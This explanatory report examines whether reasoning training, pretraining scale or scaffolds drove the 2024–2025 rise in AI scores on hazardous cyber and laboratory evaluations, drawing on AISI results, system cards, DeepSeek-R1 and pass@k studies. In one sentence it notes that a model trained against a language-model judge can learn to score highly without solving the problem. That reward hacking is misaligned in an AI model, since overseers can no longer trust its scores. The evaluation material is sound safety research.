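# Did reasoning training cause the 2024–2025 jumps in AI performance on hazardous tasks?

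## The jumps of 2024–2025 and what changed in the models

Large language models are AI systems that generate text and computer code one small piece (a token) at a time. With the right software, they can also run commands, search the web and carry out long tasks on a computer. Some of these abilities are hazardous. A model that can find flaws in a program can help an intruder as well as the program's owner, and a model that can explain why a laboratory experiment failed can also help someone who should not be running it. Governments and AI companies therefore test new models on hazardous tasks, and scores on several of these tests rose steeply between early 2024 and late 2025.

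AI companies changed how they build models in the same period. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, which it had trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering, and its competitors followed within months. Those months also brought larger models, better software around the models, web browsing and image input, so the timing alone is weak evidence that reasoning training produced most of the gains. If it did, an older model given the same training should make a similar jump. If model size was the main cause, the supply of chips is a better guide to future gains.

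### Three kinds of task and how testers score them

Exploitation means finding a flaw in software and using it to make the software do something its owner did not intend. Testers mostly measure it with capture-the-flag tasks (CTFs), which hide a secret string in a deliberately vulnerable system. An attempt succeeds only if it recovers the string, so grading needs no judgement. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that has tested more than 30 leading models since 2023, sorts its cyber tasks into four levels by the experience a human would need. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the main public record of the rise, defines an apprentice as someone with one to three years of professional experience and an expert as someone with at least ten. The report's list of milestones puts the apprentice below one year, so the labels are approximate. AISI's tasks cover malware development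 as well as exploitation.

In a troubleshooting test, the model reads a description of a laboratory experiment that has gone wrong and explains what happened or how to fix it. AISI uses open-ended questions, has other language models mark the answers, and compares the marks with those of people who have PhDs or equivalent experience. The results are weaker evidence than those of a CTF because the score depends on the marker, and AISI acknowledges that it is still working out how to validate its automated graders. In a related test, the model writes a protocol, the step-by-step instructions for an experiment. Two grading models mark each protocol out of ten, and a mark below five means that it lacks at least one component the experiment needs to work. AISI then had some of the protocols carried out in a real laboratory to check the marks.

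For multi-step attacks, testers build a cyber range, a simulated computer network where the model must complete a long chain of actions, and score how far it gets. A model can be good at the separate skills and still fail partway through the chain.

All these scores depend on how many attempts the model gets. Evaluators write pass@k for the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model solves a task 10% of the time and its attempts are independent, the chance that it fails twelve times in a row is 0.9^12, or about 28%, so it has about a 72% chance of solving the task at least once. In general, a model with chance p of success in one attempt has a 1 − (1 − p)^k chance of at least one success in k independent attempts.

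This holds for a single task, but pass@12 over a set of tasks can't be calculated from the average success rate alone. Of two models that both average 10%, one with a 10% chance on every task has a pass@12 of 72%, while one that always solves a tenth of the tasks and never solves the rest has a pass@12 of 10%.

Repeated tries are also more useful on tasks where the user can tell which try succeeded. An intruder usually knows when a break-in has worked, so pass@k is a fair measure of what he could get out of a model. It is a less fair measure for a novice who gets twelve different diagnoses of a failed experiment, because he can't tell which is right without more lab work.

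Extra tries can raise a model's score even when the right answer isn't known, though. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), OpenAI's announcement of o1-preview and its successor o1, reports o1's results on a hard mathematics competition for American high-school students. The model solved 74% of the problems when it gave one answer to each. The same model scored 83% when OpenAI took the most common of 64 answers, and 93% when a separately trained scoring function chose among 1,000 answers. A comparison between a 2023 model with one try and a 2025 model with many would therefore show a jump even if the models themselves had not improved.

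### How large the jumps were

AISI released its report in December 2025, alongside the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025). Its headline cyber result concerns apprentice-level tasks. In late 2023 the best models completed fewer than 9% of them. AISI gives just over 10% for early 2024 and 50% for the best models at the time of writing, which puts nearly all of the rise in the two years when reasoning models arrived. More attempts can't be the explanation here, because AISI as a rule runs each task ten times and reports the average success rate, which is pass@1. (Had it counted any success in twelve tries, a model with a 9% average could have scored anywhere from 9% to 68%.)

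Expert-level tasks stayed out of reach for longer. In 2025, AISI tested the first model that could complete any of them, and it reports that no model could do so before April of that year. AISI also estimated how long a human expert would need for the tasks that models complete half the time. This time rose from under ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025, doubling roughly every eight months. Models made much less progress on the cyber range, where they improved on the easiest of the first three stages but rarely passed the next two.

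The biology results rose earlier. AISI reports them relative to the score of experts, who got 38% on open-ended biology questions. The best models of 2022 scored about 40% below the experts, or roughly 23% of the marks. A model first passed the experts in early 2024, and by 2025 the best model scored about 60% above them, or roughly 61% of the marks. Model results in chemistry lagged behind those in biology, and the experts scored higher in chemistry, at 48%.

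The first model outperformed experts at troubleshooting from text in mid-2024. By the end of 2025, every frontier model that AISI tested did so, and the best scored almost 90% higher than the experts. The experts scored 44% on the biology questions, which puts the best model's score in the low 80s. Models did not surpass experts at troubleshooting from photographs until mid-2025. In late 2024, models first produced protocols that AISI's graders judged feasible. AISI also tested people with no scientific background, and those who used frontier models to write virology protocols had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible one compared with those who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9).

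So there were several jumps, at different times. Models outscored the experts on biology questions and text troubleshooting before o1-preview existed, but they produced feasible protocols and completed expert-level cyber tasks after it. The date when models overtook the experts is only a crude measure of when they improved, because it depends on how well the experts scored, and most of a model's improvement can come after that date.

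The AISI series has limits as evidence about causes. AISI does not name the models, so readers can't tell which points belong to reasoning models. The lines show the best score so far, so they never fall, and a new model that did worse than its predecessors does not appear. AISI dates each model by its first release but tested some older ones in later, updated versions, which it warns may make progress look slower than it was. It also gives models less computation at the time of use than they could benefit from. This probably understates the performance of reasoning models more than that of others, since they gain most from long runs.

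In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, a 2026 follow-up, AISI shortened its estimated doubling time from eight months to 4.7 and added that two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had exceeded even that trend. AISI reported that Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of expert-level tasks. The 4.7-month estimate covers the period since "reasoning models emerged in late 2024", as AISI is quoted in Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. This starting point shows when AISI thinks the trend changed, but choosing it does not test what caused the change.

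### What companies changed

A model's abilities in use come from several places, and a few terms keep them apart.

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The model learns to predict the next token in an enormous body of text and other data, and acquires most of its knowledge this way. Companies scale up pretraining by using a bigger model, more or better data, and more computation.

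Reasoning training comes afterwards. The model receives problems with answers that a program can check, typically in mathematics or code, and writes out a long chain of thought before answering. Training rewards right answers by making the reasoning that led to them more likely, which is a form of reinforcement learning. According to OpenAI, o1 learned in this way to correct its own mistakes, break hard steps into easier ones and try another approach when one was failing. A reasoning model is one that has had this training and writes out a chain of thought before it answers or acts.

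Inference compute is the computation used to run a model, most of it to generate tokens. OpenAI found that o1's accuracy rose both with more reinforcement learning and with more time thinking about each problem. More reinforcement learning and more inference compute usually arrive together, so it is easy to attribute the effect of one to the other.

A scaffold is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory, instructions and repeated turns. Elicitation is what evaluators do to get a model's best performance, such as adjusting the scaffold, the wording of prompts, the number of attempts and the budget. Both affect the score without changing the model itself. In one AISI experiment, a better scaffold added nearly ten percentage points.

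The table below lists the releases that matter most for the argument. Developers rarely publish the details of how they train their models, so "no" in the third column means only that the developer did not present the model as a reasoning model.

| Date | Release | Reasoning training | What else was new |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 May 2024 | GPT-4o (OpenAI) | No | Image and audio input in a single network |
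| 20 June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | No | Better coding with tools, better image reading |
| 12 September 2024 | o1-preview (OpenAI) | Yes | Nothing comparable; no browsing or image input |
| 22 October 2024 | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | No | Operating a computer (trial version), better coding |
| 5 December 2024 | o1 (OpenAI) | Yes | Image input |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 (DeepSeek) | Yes | Weights free to download; text only |
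| February 2025 | Deep research (OpenAI) | Yes | Long web searches and data analysis |
| 24 February 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | Yes | A switch for longer thinking |
| 27 February 2025 | GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) | No | Much larger pretraining |
| 16 April 2025 | o3 (OpenAI) | Yes, about ten times more | Trained tool use, images inside the chain of thought |

GPT-4o mainly changed the kinds of input a model could take. OpenAI's *Hello GPT‑4o* (2024) reported that the model matched the older GPT-4 Turbo on English text and code, and rated its cyber risk and its chemical and biological risk as low.

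Claude 3.5 Sonnet's gains are harder to attribute to reasoning training. Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card* (2024) dates the model's first release to 20 June, three months before o1-preview, and its upgrade to 22 October. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, reported a test in which models had to fix a bug in an open-source program or add a function to it. The new model solved 64% of the problems, compared with 38% for the previous flagship, Claude 3 Opus. This was a large gain on work close to some cyber tasks. The October version improved further, reaching 49.0% on SWE-bench Verified, a standard test of software repair, according to Campus Technology's *Anthropic Releases Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Haiku* (2024).

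The most informative release in the table is o1-preview, because OpenAI made one large change, the addition of reasoning training. The gains over GPT-4o were large on average but very uneven. On a set of graduate-level science questions, OpenAI reported that scores rose from about 60% to 89% in physics, from 40% to 60% in chemistry, and from 62% to 66% in biology. These questions don't test troubleshooting, but the small gain in biology is a reason not to assume that reasoning training improves performance equally in every hazardous domain. The full o1 added image input. *OpenAI o1*, on the study-notes site Awesome Papernotes, dates that model's system card (the developer's safety report) to 5 December.

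Other companies caught up in early 2025. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released R1 in January. By late February, *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code* (Willison, 2025) listed reasoning models from OpenAI, xAI, Google, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen family, and described Claude 3.7 Sonnet as Anthropic's first. OpenAI also added deep research to ChatGPT in February. It used a version of the still unreleased o3 for long web searches, so it combined reasoning training with browsing.

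Claude 3.7 Sonnet lets the user choose between a normal answer and a longer period of thinking. Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet* describes it as an ordinary model and a reasoning model in one. Comparing the two modes helps identify causes because the model stays the same and only the thinking varies. But turning thinking off doesn't undo reasoning training, so the comparison measures the effect of the thinking and leaves out any effect the training had on normal answers.

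GPT-4.5 came three days later. OpenAI enlarged its pretraining but left out the long chain of thought that o1-preview used. OpenAI wrote in *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) that the model "doesn't think before it responds". The company treated pretraining and reasoning as complementary, and expected models like GPT-4.5 to become stronger foundations for reasoning models.

OpenAI's o3 changed several things at once. OpenAI (2025) described roughly ten times more training compute in the reinforcement learning stage and a similar increase in reasoning at the time of use. It had also used reinforcement learning to teach the model when to call tools such as web search and a code interpreter, and the model could crop and rotate images while reasoning. A higher score for o3 than for o1 could come from any of these changes. It is also unclear how to classify gains from tool use. Because o3 learned to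 use tools through the same kind of training as its reasoning, these gains could reasonably be attributed to either the tools or reinforcement learning.

### What "mostly caused by" can mean

Even with perfect experiments, it would be hard to measure how much each cause contributed, because the causes interact. To attack a practice system, a model needs tools to carry out its plan and good reasoning to learn much from the results of the commands it runs. AISI thinks it likely that better reasoning and better scaffolds "are interacting to enhance model performance".

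An invented example makes the difficulty exact. Suppose evaluators test four combinations on the same tasks and find these success rates:

| | Old scaffold | New scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Without reasoning training | 5% | 10% |
| With reasoning training | 15% | 40% |

The total gain is 35 percentage points, from 5% to 40%. How much of it is credited to reasoning training and how much to the new scaffold depends on which is counted first. If reasoning training is counted first, it adds 10 points (5% to 15%) and the scaffold adds the other 25. If the scaffold is counted first, it adds 5 points (5% to 10%) and reasoning training adds the other 30. The order matters because reasoning training alone adds 10 points and the scaffold alone adds 5, while the remaining 20 appear only when both are present.

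"Reasoning training caused most of the gain" can then be read in at least three ways. The first is how much reasoning training would have added by itself, which is 10 of the 35 points (29%). The second is how much of the gain would disappear if reasoning training were removed from the finished system, which is 30 points (86%). But removing the scaffold instead would lower the score by 25 points (71%), and since the two shares add up to 157%, they can't be separate parts of the same gain. The third reading averages each component's contribution over the two orders in which they could be added, which gives reasoning training 20 points (57%) and the scaffold 15 (43%). These averages, which economists call Shapley values, add up to the whole gain, but they don't describe what happens in either order.

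In this example, reasoning training accounts for more of the gain than the scaffold does on all three readings, but for more than half of it on only two. Two people could therefore agree on every number in the table and still disagree about whether reasoning training caused most of the gain.

The size of the interaction between reasoning training and scaffold also depends on the scale used. In percentage points, the effect of reasoning training appears three times as large with the new scaffold as with the old one. In ratios, reasoning training triples the score with one scaffold and quadruples it with the other, so much of the interaction disappears. This is a concern for the AISI cyber figures, which start near zero, where a large relative improvement adds only a few percentage points.

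The fair comparison is between reasoning training and the *improvement* in pretraining from 2023 to 2025. The models of 2023 were pretrained too, so the presence of pretraining can't explain the change in scores, even though on the second reading it causes everything, because every score would fall to nothing without it. The developers of the leading closed models have not published enough to measure the improvement in pretraining directly.

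The design of an experiment determines which of these questions it answers. Turning thinking off in a 2025 model inside a 2025 scaffold tests the effect of removing reasoning, and will tend to give a large figure for the same reason that the invented example gives 30 points. Running a newly trained reasoning model in a 2023 scaffold tests the effect of adding reasoning, and will tend to give a small figure.

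## The case that reasoning training is the common cause

OpenAI has stated this view most plainly. In February 2025 it rated deep research, its web-searching system, a medium risk in four areas: cyber attacks, weapons (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), persuasion, and acting without supervision. No earlier OpenAI model had reached medium in cyber. OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) offers one explanation for the rise and does not vary it by area. The o-series, OpenAI's line of reasoning models from o1 onwards, had gained capability "because of their ability to reason and leverage test-time compute". (Test-time compute is another name for inference compute.)

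The sentence comes from a passage explaining why OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards. OpenAI cites no experiment for it, so it is an insider's judgement, but OpenAI knows which of its models share the same pretraining, while outsiders have to guess. OpenAI (2024) had already anticipated such an effect in the *OpenAI o1 System Card*, writing that training a model to produce a chain of thought could bring large benefits and also increase the risks that come from "heightened intelligence". When it released o3 in April 2025, OpenAI added that more compute improved performance in reinforcement learning, as it had in pretraining, and that o3 outperformed o1 even at equal cost and speed.

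On this view, reasoning training teaches a model general problem-solving habits that carry over to tasks outside the training set. A model can therefore get better at attacking networks without being trained to attack them.

### How reasoning training works

OpenAI keeps its method secret, so the best public example comes from DeepSeek. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes two models that both started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which had only been pretrained. R1-Zero then received only reinforcement learning, while R1, the main release, received a mix of reinforcement learning and other kinds of training.

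A round of training begins with a question that has a known answer. The model writes 16 answers to it, each with the reasoning first and the conclusion afterwards. They differ because the model picks its tokens partly at random. A program then checks them. For a mathematics problem it compares the final result with the correct one, and for a programming problem it runs the code against a set of tests. A right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0. (A separate reward, left out of the examples below, encourages the model to keep its reasoning and its answer in their marked places.)

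DeepSeek next compares each answer with the others in its group. The advantage of answer i is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, r₂, …, r₁₆)) / std(r₁, r₂, …, r₁₆)

If four of the 16 answers are right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If only one answer is right, its advantage is +3.87, so training reinforces a rare success much more strongly than a common one. If all 16 are right, or all 16 wrong, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from that question. The method therefore needs questions that the model can already answer some of the time.

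Finally, DeepSeek adjusts the model to make answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. It limits how far one update can move the model and penalizes drifting too far from a reference copy, which it replaces every 400 steps. Each step covers 512 answers to 32 questions, so R1-Zero's 10,400 steps covered about 5.3 million answers.

An older and widely used method trains a second model, usually about as large as the first, to predict how well an answer will turn out. Guo and colleagues point out that such predictions are hard to make for long reasoning, because the first model may later revise or contradict what it wrote at the start. Using the group's average removes the need for the second model.

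R1-Zero's average score on the American high-school mathematics competition that OpenAI had used for o1 rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during this training. Some of the rise may come from learning to give a usable answer, since a newly pretrained model has had little practice at following instructions. But a difference in pretraining can't explain the gain, because both scores build on the same pretrained model.

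The model's answers also grew longer, although training did not reward length. The model began checking earlier steps and trying alternative approaches, and at one point in training it suddenly started using the word "wait" much more often. In an example DeepSeek published, the model stops partway through an algebra problem, announces an "aha moment" and goes back to the original equation. OpenAI had described similar habits in o1.

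The reward rule helps explain how these habits can appear without anyone teaching them. The program checks only the final answer, so if the model makes a false start, corrects it and reaches the right answer, the update makes the whole sequence more likely, including the correction. The habits may not have been new, however. DeepSeek's pretraining data contained a lot of mathematics and code, and Guo and colleagues believe that pretrained models already have substantial potential for complex reasoning.

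DeepSeek trained R1 in more stages than R1-Zero. It started with several thousand examples of readable reasoning, applied reinforcement learning, then trained the model on about 600,000 reasoning samples and 200,000 others, and finished with a second round of reinforcement learning. R1 was barely better than R1-Zero at competition mathematics (79.8% against 77.9%), but it scored much higher on tests of following instructions (83.3% against 46.6%) and code editing (53.3% against 12.2%). Guo and colleagues credit part of the improvement in code editing to ordinary training data about software.

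An agent in a cyber test must follow instructions and edit code over a long session. If other developers used similar recipes, comparing a reasoning model with an older model would overstate the effect of reasoning training, because the difference would include gains from the rest of the recipe.

DeepSeek's openness helped the method spread. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* quotes a researcher who called R1 "quite influential" among her colleagues in AI. A shared method could explain why models from different companies improved at about the same time, though shared chips and shared ideas about pretraining could explain that too.

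### Why one change could raise all three kinds of score

The training questions DeepSeek describes include some cipher puzzles, but no other security exercises and no questions about failed experiments. If training on such questions improved performance on hazardous tasks, models must have applied reasoning habits they learned on other kinds of problems.

There is reason to expect some transfer, because CTFs and troubleshooting tests both reward a model for giving up a bad guess. In a CTF, the first idea about where the flaw lies is often wrong, and a model that keeps trying variations of it will run out of attempts. In a troubleshooting test, several causes may fit the most obvious symptom, but only one may fit the rest of the description. A model that answers at once can easily give the most common cause, while one that checks each possible cause against the evidence has a better chance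 of finding the right one.

The habits matter more on a cyber range because errors accumulate. Suppose an attack has 32 steps, all of which must succeed, and each succeeds independently with the same probability. If that probability is 90%, the whole attack succeeds about 3% of the time (0.9^32). At 95% it succeeds 19% of the time, and at 98% it succeeds 52% of the time.

If the model still gets 90% of steps right on the first try, but detects 80% of its errors and retries those steps once, its success rate per step rises to 0.9 + (0.1 × 0.8 × 0.9) = 97.2%. It then completes the attack about 40% of the time, almost twelve times as often as without retries, even though it is no better at any step on the first try.

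| Reliability of each step | 4 steps | 12 steps | 32 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 66% | 28% | 3% |
| 95% | 81% | 54% | 19% |
| 90%, noticing 80% of errors and retrying once | 89% | 71% | 40% |
| 98% | 92% | 78% | 52% |

The table also shows how a single cause could produce jumps that look unrelated. Checking and retrying raises the success rate on a four-step problem from 66% to 89%, which looks like steady progress, but it moves success on a 32-step problem from nearly impossible to fairly likely.

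Detecting more errors helps more here than allowing more retries. If the model still detects only 80% of its errors but can retry without limit, the 32-step chain succeeds 49% of the time. If it detects every error and retries once, the chain succeeds 72% of the time.

The arithmetic above leaves out false alarms, which would make checking less useful. Pattern Labs, a security company that tested o3 before its release, found that the model sometimes failed to recognise its own progress. The *OpenAI o3 and o4-mini System Card* (2025) reports that o3 could mistake a minor setback for a serious failure and change its whole strategy.

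The assumption that every step is equally hard is a bigger problem. A chain with 31 steps at 99% and one step at 5% succeeds about 4% of the time, nearly the same as a chain of 32 steps at 90%. But if the model detects every error and retries once, the chain of equal steps rises to 72%, while the chain with one very hard step rises only to about 10%, because a model that lacks the knowledge for a step will usually fail it again.

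OpenAI's cyber ranges look more like the chain with one very hard step. OpenAI built two and tested each model with only the goal, with a rough plan, and with part of the solution written as code. With only the goal or the rough plan, no model solved either range in any of 12 attempts. With the partial code, o3 solved both at a high rate. On the larger range, models given the plan got stuck at one stage. AISI's range results were similar, with progress on the easiest stage and little beyond it. The compounding of small errors explains how reasoning training could produce a sudden jump on cyber ranges, but up to mid-2025 missing skills seem to have held the models back at least as much as small errors did.

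### How large the effect might be

A little under a year after o1 appeared, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, tried to estimate how much more pretraining compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1. It called this the compute-equivalent gain from reasoning training.

Epoch took a family of models, such as OpenAI's GPT series, and fitted an S-shaped curve relating each model's pretraining compute to its score on a test. It then found the point on the curve that matched the reasoning model's score and read off the compute. If f is the fitted curve, s the reasoning model's score and C the compute used to train the ordinary model, then

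compute-equivalent gain = f⁻¹(s) / C

On a set of graduate-level science questions, Epoch estimated that o1's improvement over GPT-4o was equivalent to using about nine times as much compute. It made the same comparison with two mathematics tests and other pairs of models. Its central estimate was a gain of roughly 10 times, with a range from 1 (no gain) to 100. Epoch thinks the reasoning training itself most likely added less than 20% to the compute. If the central estimate is right, reasoning training was plausibly a larger advance on these tests than the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models.

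The range is wide partly because of the method. An S-shaped curve is nearly flat at the top, so a few extra points for a high-scoring model can correspond to several times as much compute. For very large gains, the equivalent model could not be built, because Epoch notes that there is not enough text to pretrain it.

Epoch also used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to separate the effect of reasoning training from that of longer thinking. It compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, once with the newer model's thinking off and once with it on. Epoch estimated the effect of training from the gain with thinking off, and the effect of longer thinking from the additional gain with thinking on. By this estimate, the two contributed about equally. Because such gains multiply, splitting a tenfold gain evenly gives about 3.2 times for each.

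This split depends on Claude 3.7 Sonnet being simply Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training. Epoch finds that plausible because Anthropic described the newer model, with thinking off, as an upgraded version of the older one, but Anthropic may have changed other things too. The two shares are also hard to separate. Even with thinking off, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor, so part of the gain that Epoch assigned to training may have come from longer answers. Turning thinking on multiplied the tokens by another 10 to 20.

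Epoch calls several parts of its own method "quite suspicious". It had few data points, and some of the scores may be contaminated. The total gain also depends on how long the evaluators let the model think. Some of the model pairs are guesses. For example, o3 may have been built on GPT-4.1 rather than GPT-4o, in which case comparing it with GPT-4o would credit reasoning with improvements that came from elsewhere. Epoch also left other improvements in training methods out of its curve, and suspects that this made the gain from reasoning look too small.

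None of these tests measures a hazardous task. Epoch's wider comparison, which covered every test in its collection with scores for a matching pair of models, comes closest to showing how far the effect extends. About 10% of the tests showed essentially no improvement, and scores on most of the others rose by more than five percentage points. Scores rose a great deal in competition mathematics but barely at all in writing fiction and guessing where a photograph was taken.

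Epoch's tentative explanation is that developers can train models most effectively on tasks whose answers are easy to check. It acknowledges that reasoning models also did better on some tests that involve images or open-ended answers. It also warns that benchmarks are mostly closed questions with clear answers, which suit reasoning models best. An improvement on 90% of benchmarks therefore doesn't imply an improvement on 90% of real work. CTFs have answers that are easy to check, so Epoch's result supports the view more strongly for exploitation than for laboratory work.

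### What the view predicts

If reasoning training is the main cause, the largest gains should be on tasks where a program can check success. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* explains that reinforcement learning suits mathematics and code because their answers can be verified, while human preferences are subjective. Guo and colleagues left mathematical proofs out of their training questions because it is hard to tell whether a proof is correct. They also avoided using a language model as the judge when training R1-Zero, because the model being trained can learn to get high scores from the judge without solving the problem.

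A captured flag is as easy to check as a numerical answer, so developers can train models directly on capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges. When a model's idea fails during a CTF, it gets useful feedback from the system. A written question about troubleshooting a lab experiment gives no such feedback, because the model can't rerun the experiment.

Gains should be smaller where performance is limited by knowledge or tacit skill (know-how that people pick up by doing the work and rarely write down). One test in OpenAI's deep research evaluation includes laboratory questions whose answers are supposed to be known only to people who have tried the protocol. If an answer isn't in any text the model has read and can't be worked out from the question, longer reasoning won't produce it.

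The prediction about laboratory work is less clear-cut than it looks, because developers can turn hard-to-check questions into checkable ones. DeepSeek trained R1 on 22,000 multiple-choice science questions, 31% of them about biology and 47% about chemistry. To train deep research, OpenAI also used open-ended tasks, which a reasoning model graded against a written marking scheme. The same approach would work for troubleshooting questions. A large gain on laboratory work would count against the simple version of the view, in which models learn habits from mathematics and code and transfer them to other subjects. But a supporter could answer that the developer had also trained the model on biology.

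Software repair is a difficult case for the simple version of this view. A program can check a repair by running tests, so repair should be one of the tasks that gain most. Yet Guo and colleagues report that R1 was not much better at software engineering than DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary model built on the same base. They attribute this to slow tests, which kept them from using much reinforcement learning on such tasks. On their account, practice on mathematics and short programming problems did not transfer well to longer work on real software, which is closer to exploitation than competition mathematics is. R1 also could not use tools. OpenAI, by contrast, used reinforcement learning to train o3 in tool use, and it attributes the CTF gains of o3 and o4-mini to better tool use and an ability to make use of long attempts. The view is therefore more plausible if "reasoning training" includes practice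 with tools than if it means only mathematics and code puzzles.

The view would be less plausible if a model with much more pretraining but no reasoning training matched the reasoning models of its generation on CTFs, or if scores rose just as steeply before September 2024 as after it. A reasoning model doing equally well on hazardous tasks with its thinking mode off would also count against the view, but less strongly, because turning the mode off doesn't remove the effects of the training.

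Better scaffolds would also produce a larger gain on CTFs than on laboratory questions, because a CTF requires a model to run commands and read the results, while a written question about a failed experiment requires no tools. That pattern would therefore be weaker evidence for reasoning training as the cause than it seems. To tell the two explanations apart, evaluators have to run models with and without reasoning training in the same scaffold, with the same tools and number of attempts.

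## The case for larger and better pretraining

A model can't explain why an experiment failed if its training data didn't cover the technique involved, and practice on algebra problems won't supply that information. Most of a model's knowledge comes from pretraining, so a model trained on more and better text should have more of the knowledge a hazardous task requires. This fits AISI's results in biology, where models outscored experts before o1-preview existed.

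In the strongest form of this view, pretraining supplies the solutions as well as the facts. Reinforcement learning can only reward an answer that the model has written, so the base model (the model before reasoning training) must sometimes find the right answer without help. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) cites a similar theoretical result that, in many settings, reinforcement learning needs a base model that already gives good answers a reasonable probability. Pretraining would then limit how well the model can perform, and reasoning training would bring its ordinary performance closer to that limit.

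A model's score can rise a lot without the model gaining any new ability. Suppose a base model solves a task on 5% of its tries. Over 64 independent tries, it has a 1 − 0.95^64, or about 96%, chance of solving the task at least once. If training then raises its success rate to 40%, its score on a single try is eight times as high, even though the base model could already solve the task.

| Success rate per try | 1 try | 8 tries | 64 tries | 4,096 tries |
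|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.8% | 6% | 98% |
| 5% | 5% | 34% | 96% | over 99.9% |
| 40% | 40% | 98% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

But whether a model seems able to do a task depends on how many tries the tester allows. If training raises the success rate per try from 0.1% to 5%, the chance of solving the task at least once in 64 tries rises from 6% to 96%, which looks like a new ability. With 4,096 tries, the base model would nearly always have solved the task too.

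### What base models can do with many tries

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared open models before and after reasoning training, giving each up to 1,024 tries per problem. In mathematics they used Qwen2.5 models of 7 to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. They also tested models on programming problems and on mathematics problems that include images. The paper was a Best Paper Runner-up at NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference.

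The trained models did better with one try, but the base models caught up and usually overtook them as the number of tries grew. On one set of science and mathematics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more than its trained version when each had 128 tries.

The same thing happened over the course of training. Yue and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics and tested it on problems that they had held back:

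| Training steps | Solved with 1 try | Solved at least once in 256 tries |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Because a base model with hundreds of tries will sometimes guess the right number, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest solvable problems. In a set of school mathematics problems, the base model had solved 25 of these, and for 24 of them at least one correct answer came with valid reasoning. They saw the same pattern in programming, where passing every test by luck is nearly impossible.

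They also checked which problems each model solved. The base model solved 23 of 30 competition problems, including all 19 that the trained model solved. In a published sample of programming problems, the trained model solved 20, and the base model solved all but one of those.

The decline at high numbers of tries did not occur with every training algorithm. Yue and colleagues compared six, and one, Reinforce++, scored about half a percentage point above the base model at 256 tries on all three sets of problems. That margin is too small to show that the model learned anything new, but it does show that training need not narrow what a model can solve.

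Yue and colleagues also contrast reasoning training with distillation, in which a model learns to imitate a stronger model's written reasoning. This contrast matters more for the history of 2024 and 2025. A distilled 7-billion-parameter model solved more problems than its base model at every number of tries, so they conclude that distillation can add new ways of reasoning. If a company distils a reasoning model into its next model, reasoning training can therefore expand the range of problems the next model can solve, even if it could not do so for the first.

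Yue and colleagues left open whether much longer training would change the result. They also noted that their models answered in one go, without interacting with an environment. Models in cyber tests do interact with one, taking actions and seeing what happens.

### Whether longer or different training adds new tasks

ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning, 2025) tested longer training on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, with added measures to keep its answers varied. According to *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025), ProRL's developers hold that the ceiling appears in subjects where the base model was already well trained, and that reinforcement learning can extend a model's reasoning considerably in other subjects.

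Wu and colleagues then compared ProRL's models with their starting model question by question, allowing at least 1,024 tries per question. ProRL's second version solved 48 questions that the starting model never solved, but it failed on 175 that the starting model had solved. The losses outnumber the gains largely because the starting model had solved 2,563 of the 3,404 questions, which left only 841 to gain. ProRL gained about 6% of those 841 and lost about 7% of the 2,563. Some of the changes in both directions are probably luck, because a model that solves a question once in several thousand tries could easily miss it if the test were repeated.

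The results varied widely by task. On a hard graph-colouring puzzle, ProRL solved 96% of the questions with one try and the starting model solved 12%, but both reached 100% with 2,048 tries. On a puzzle about counting legs, ProRL solved 28% with one try and the starting model solved 4%, but with 1,024 tries ProRL solved 30% and the starting model solved 40%. On three other puzzles, ProRL still led at the largest number of tries Wu and colleagues allowed.

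ProRL and this re-examination both start from a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, so they measure the effect of adding more reasoning training to a model that had already learned from a reasoning model. Neither isolates the effect of pretraining.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, question the use of 256-try scores to judge reasoning training. (RLVR, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, is the usual technical name for the reinforcement learning in reasoning training.) During training, a model typically tries each problem about eight times. If one of the eight tries succeeds, the model's success rate on that problem is probably around 1 in 8, which makes at least one success in 256 tries practically certain. More training on that problem can't improve the 256-try score, but it can make the model's answers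 less varied and so hurt its chances on other problems. In one of their runs, the last 15 of 20 passes through the training problems raised the one-try score from 37.3% to 37.7% and lowered the 256-try score from 75.2% to 70.6%.

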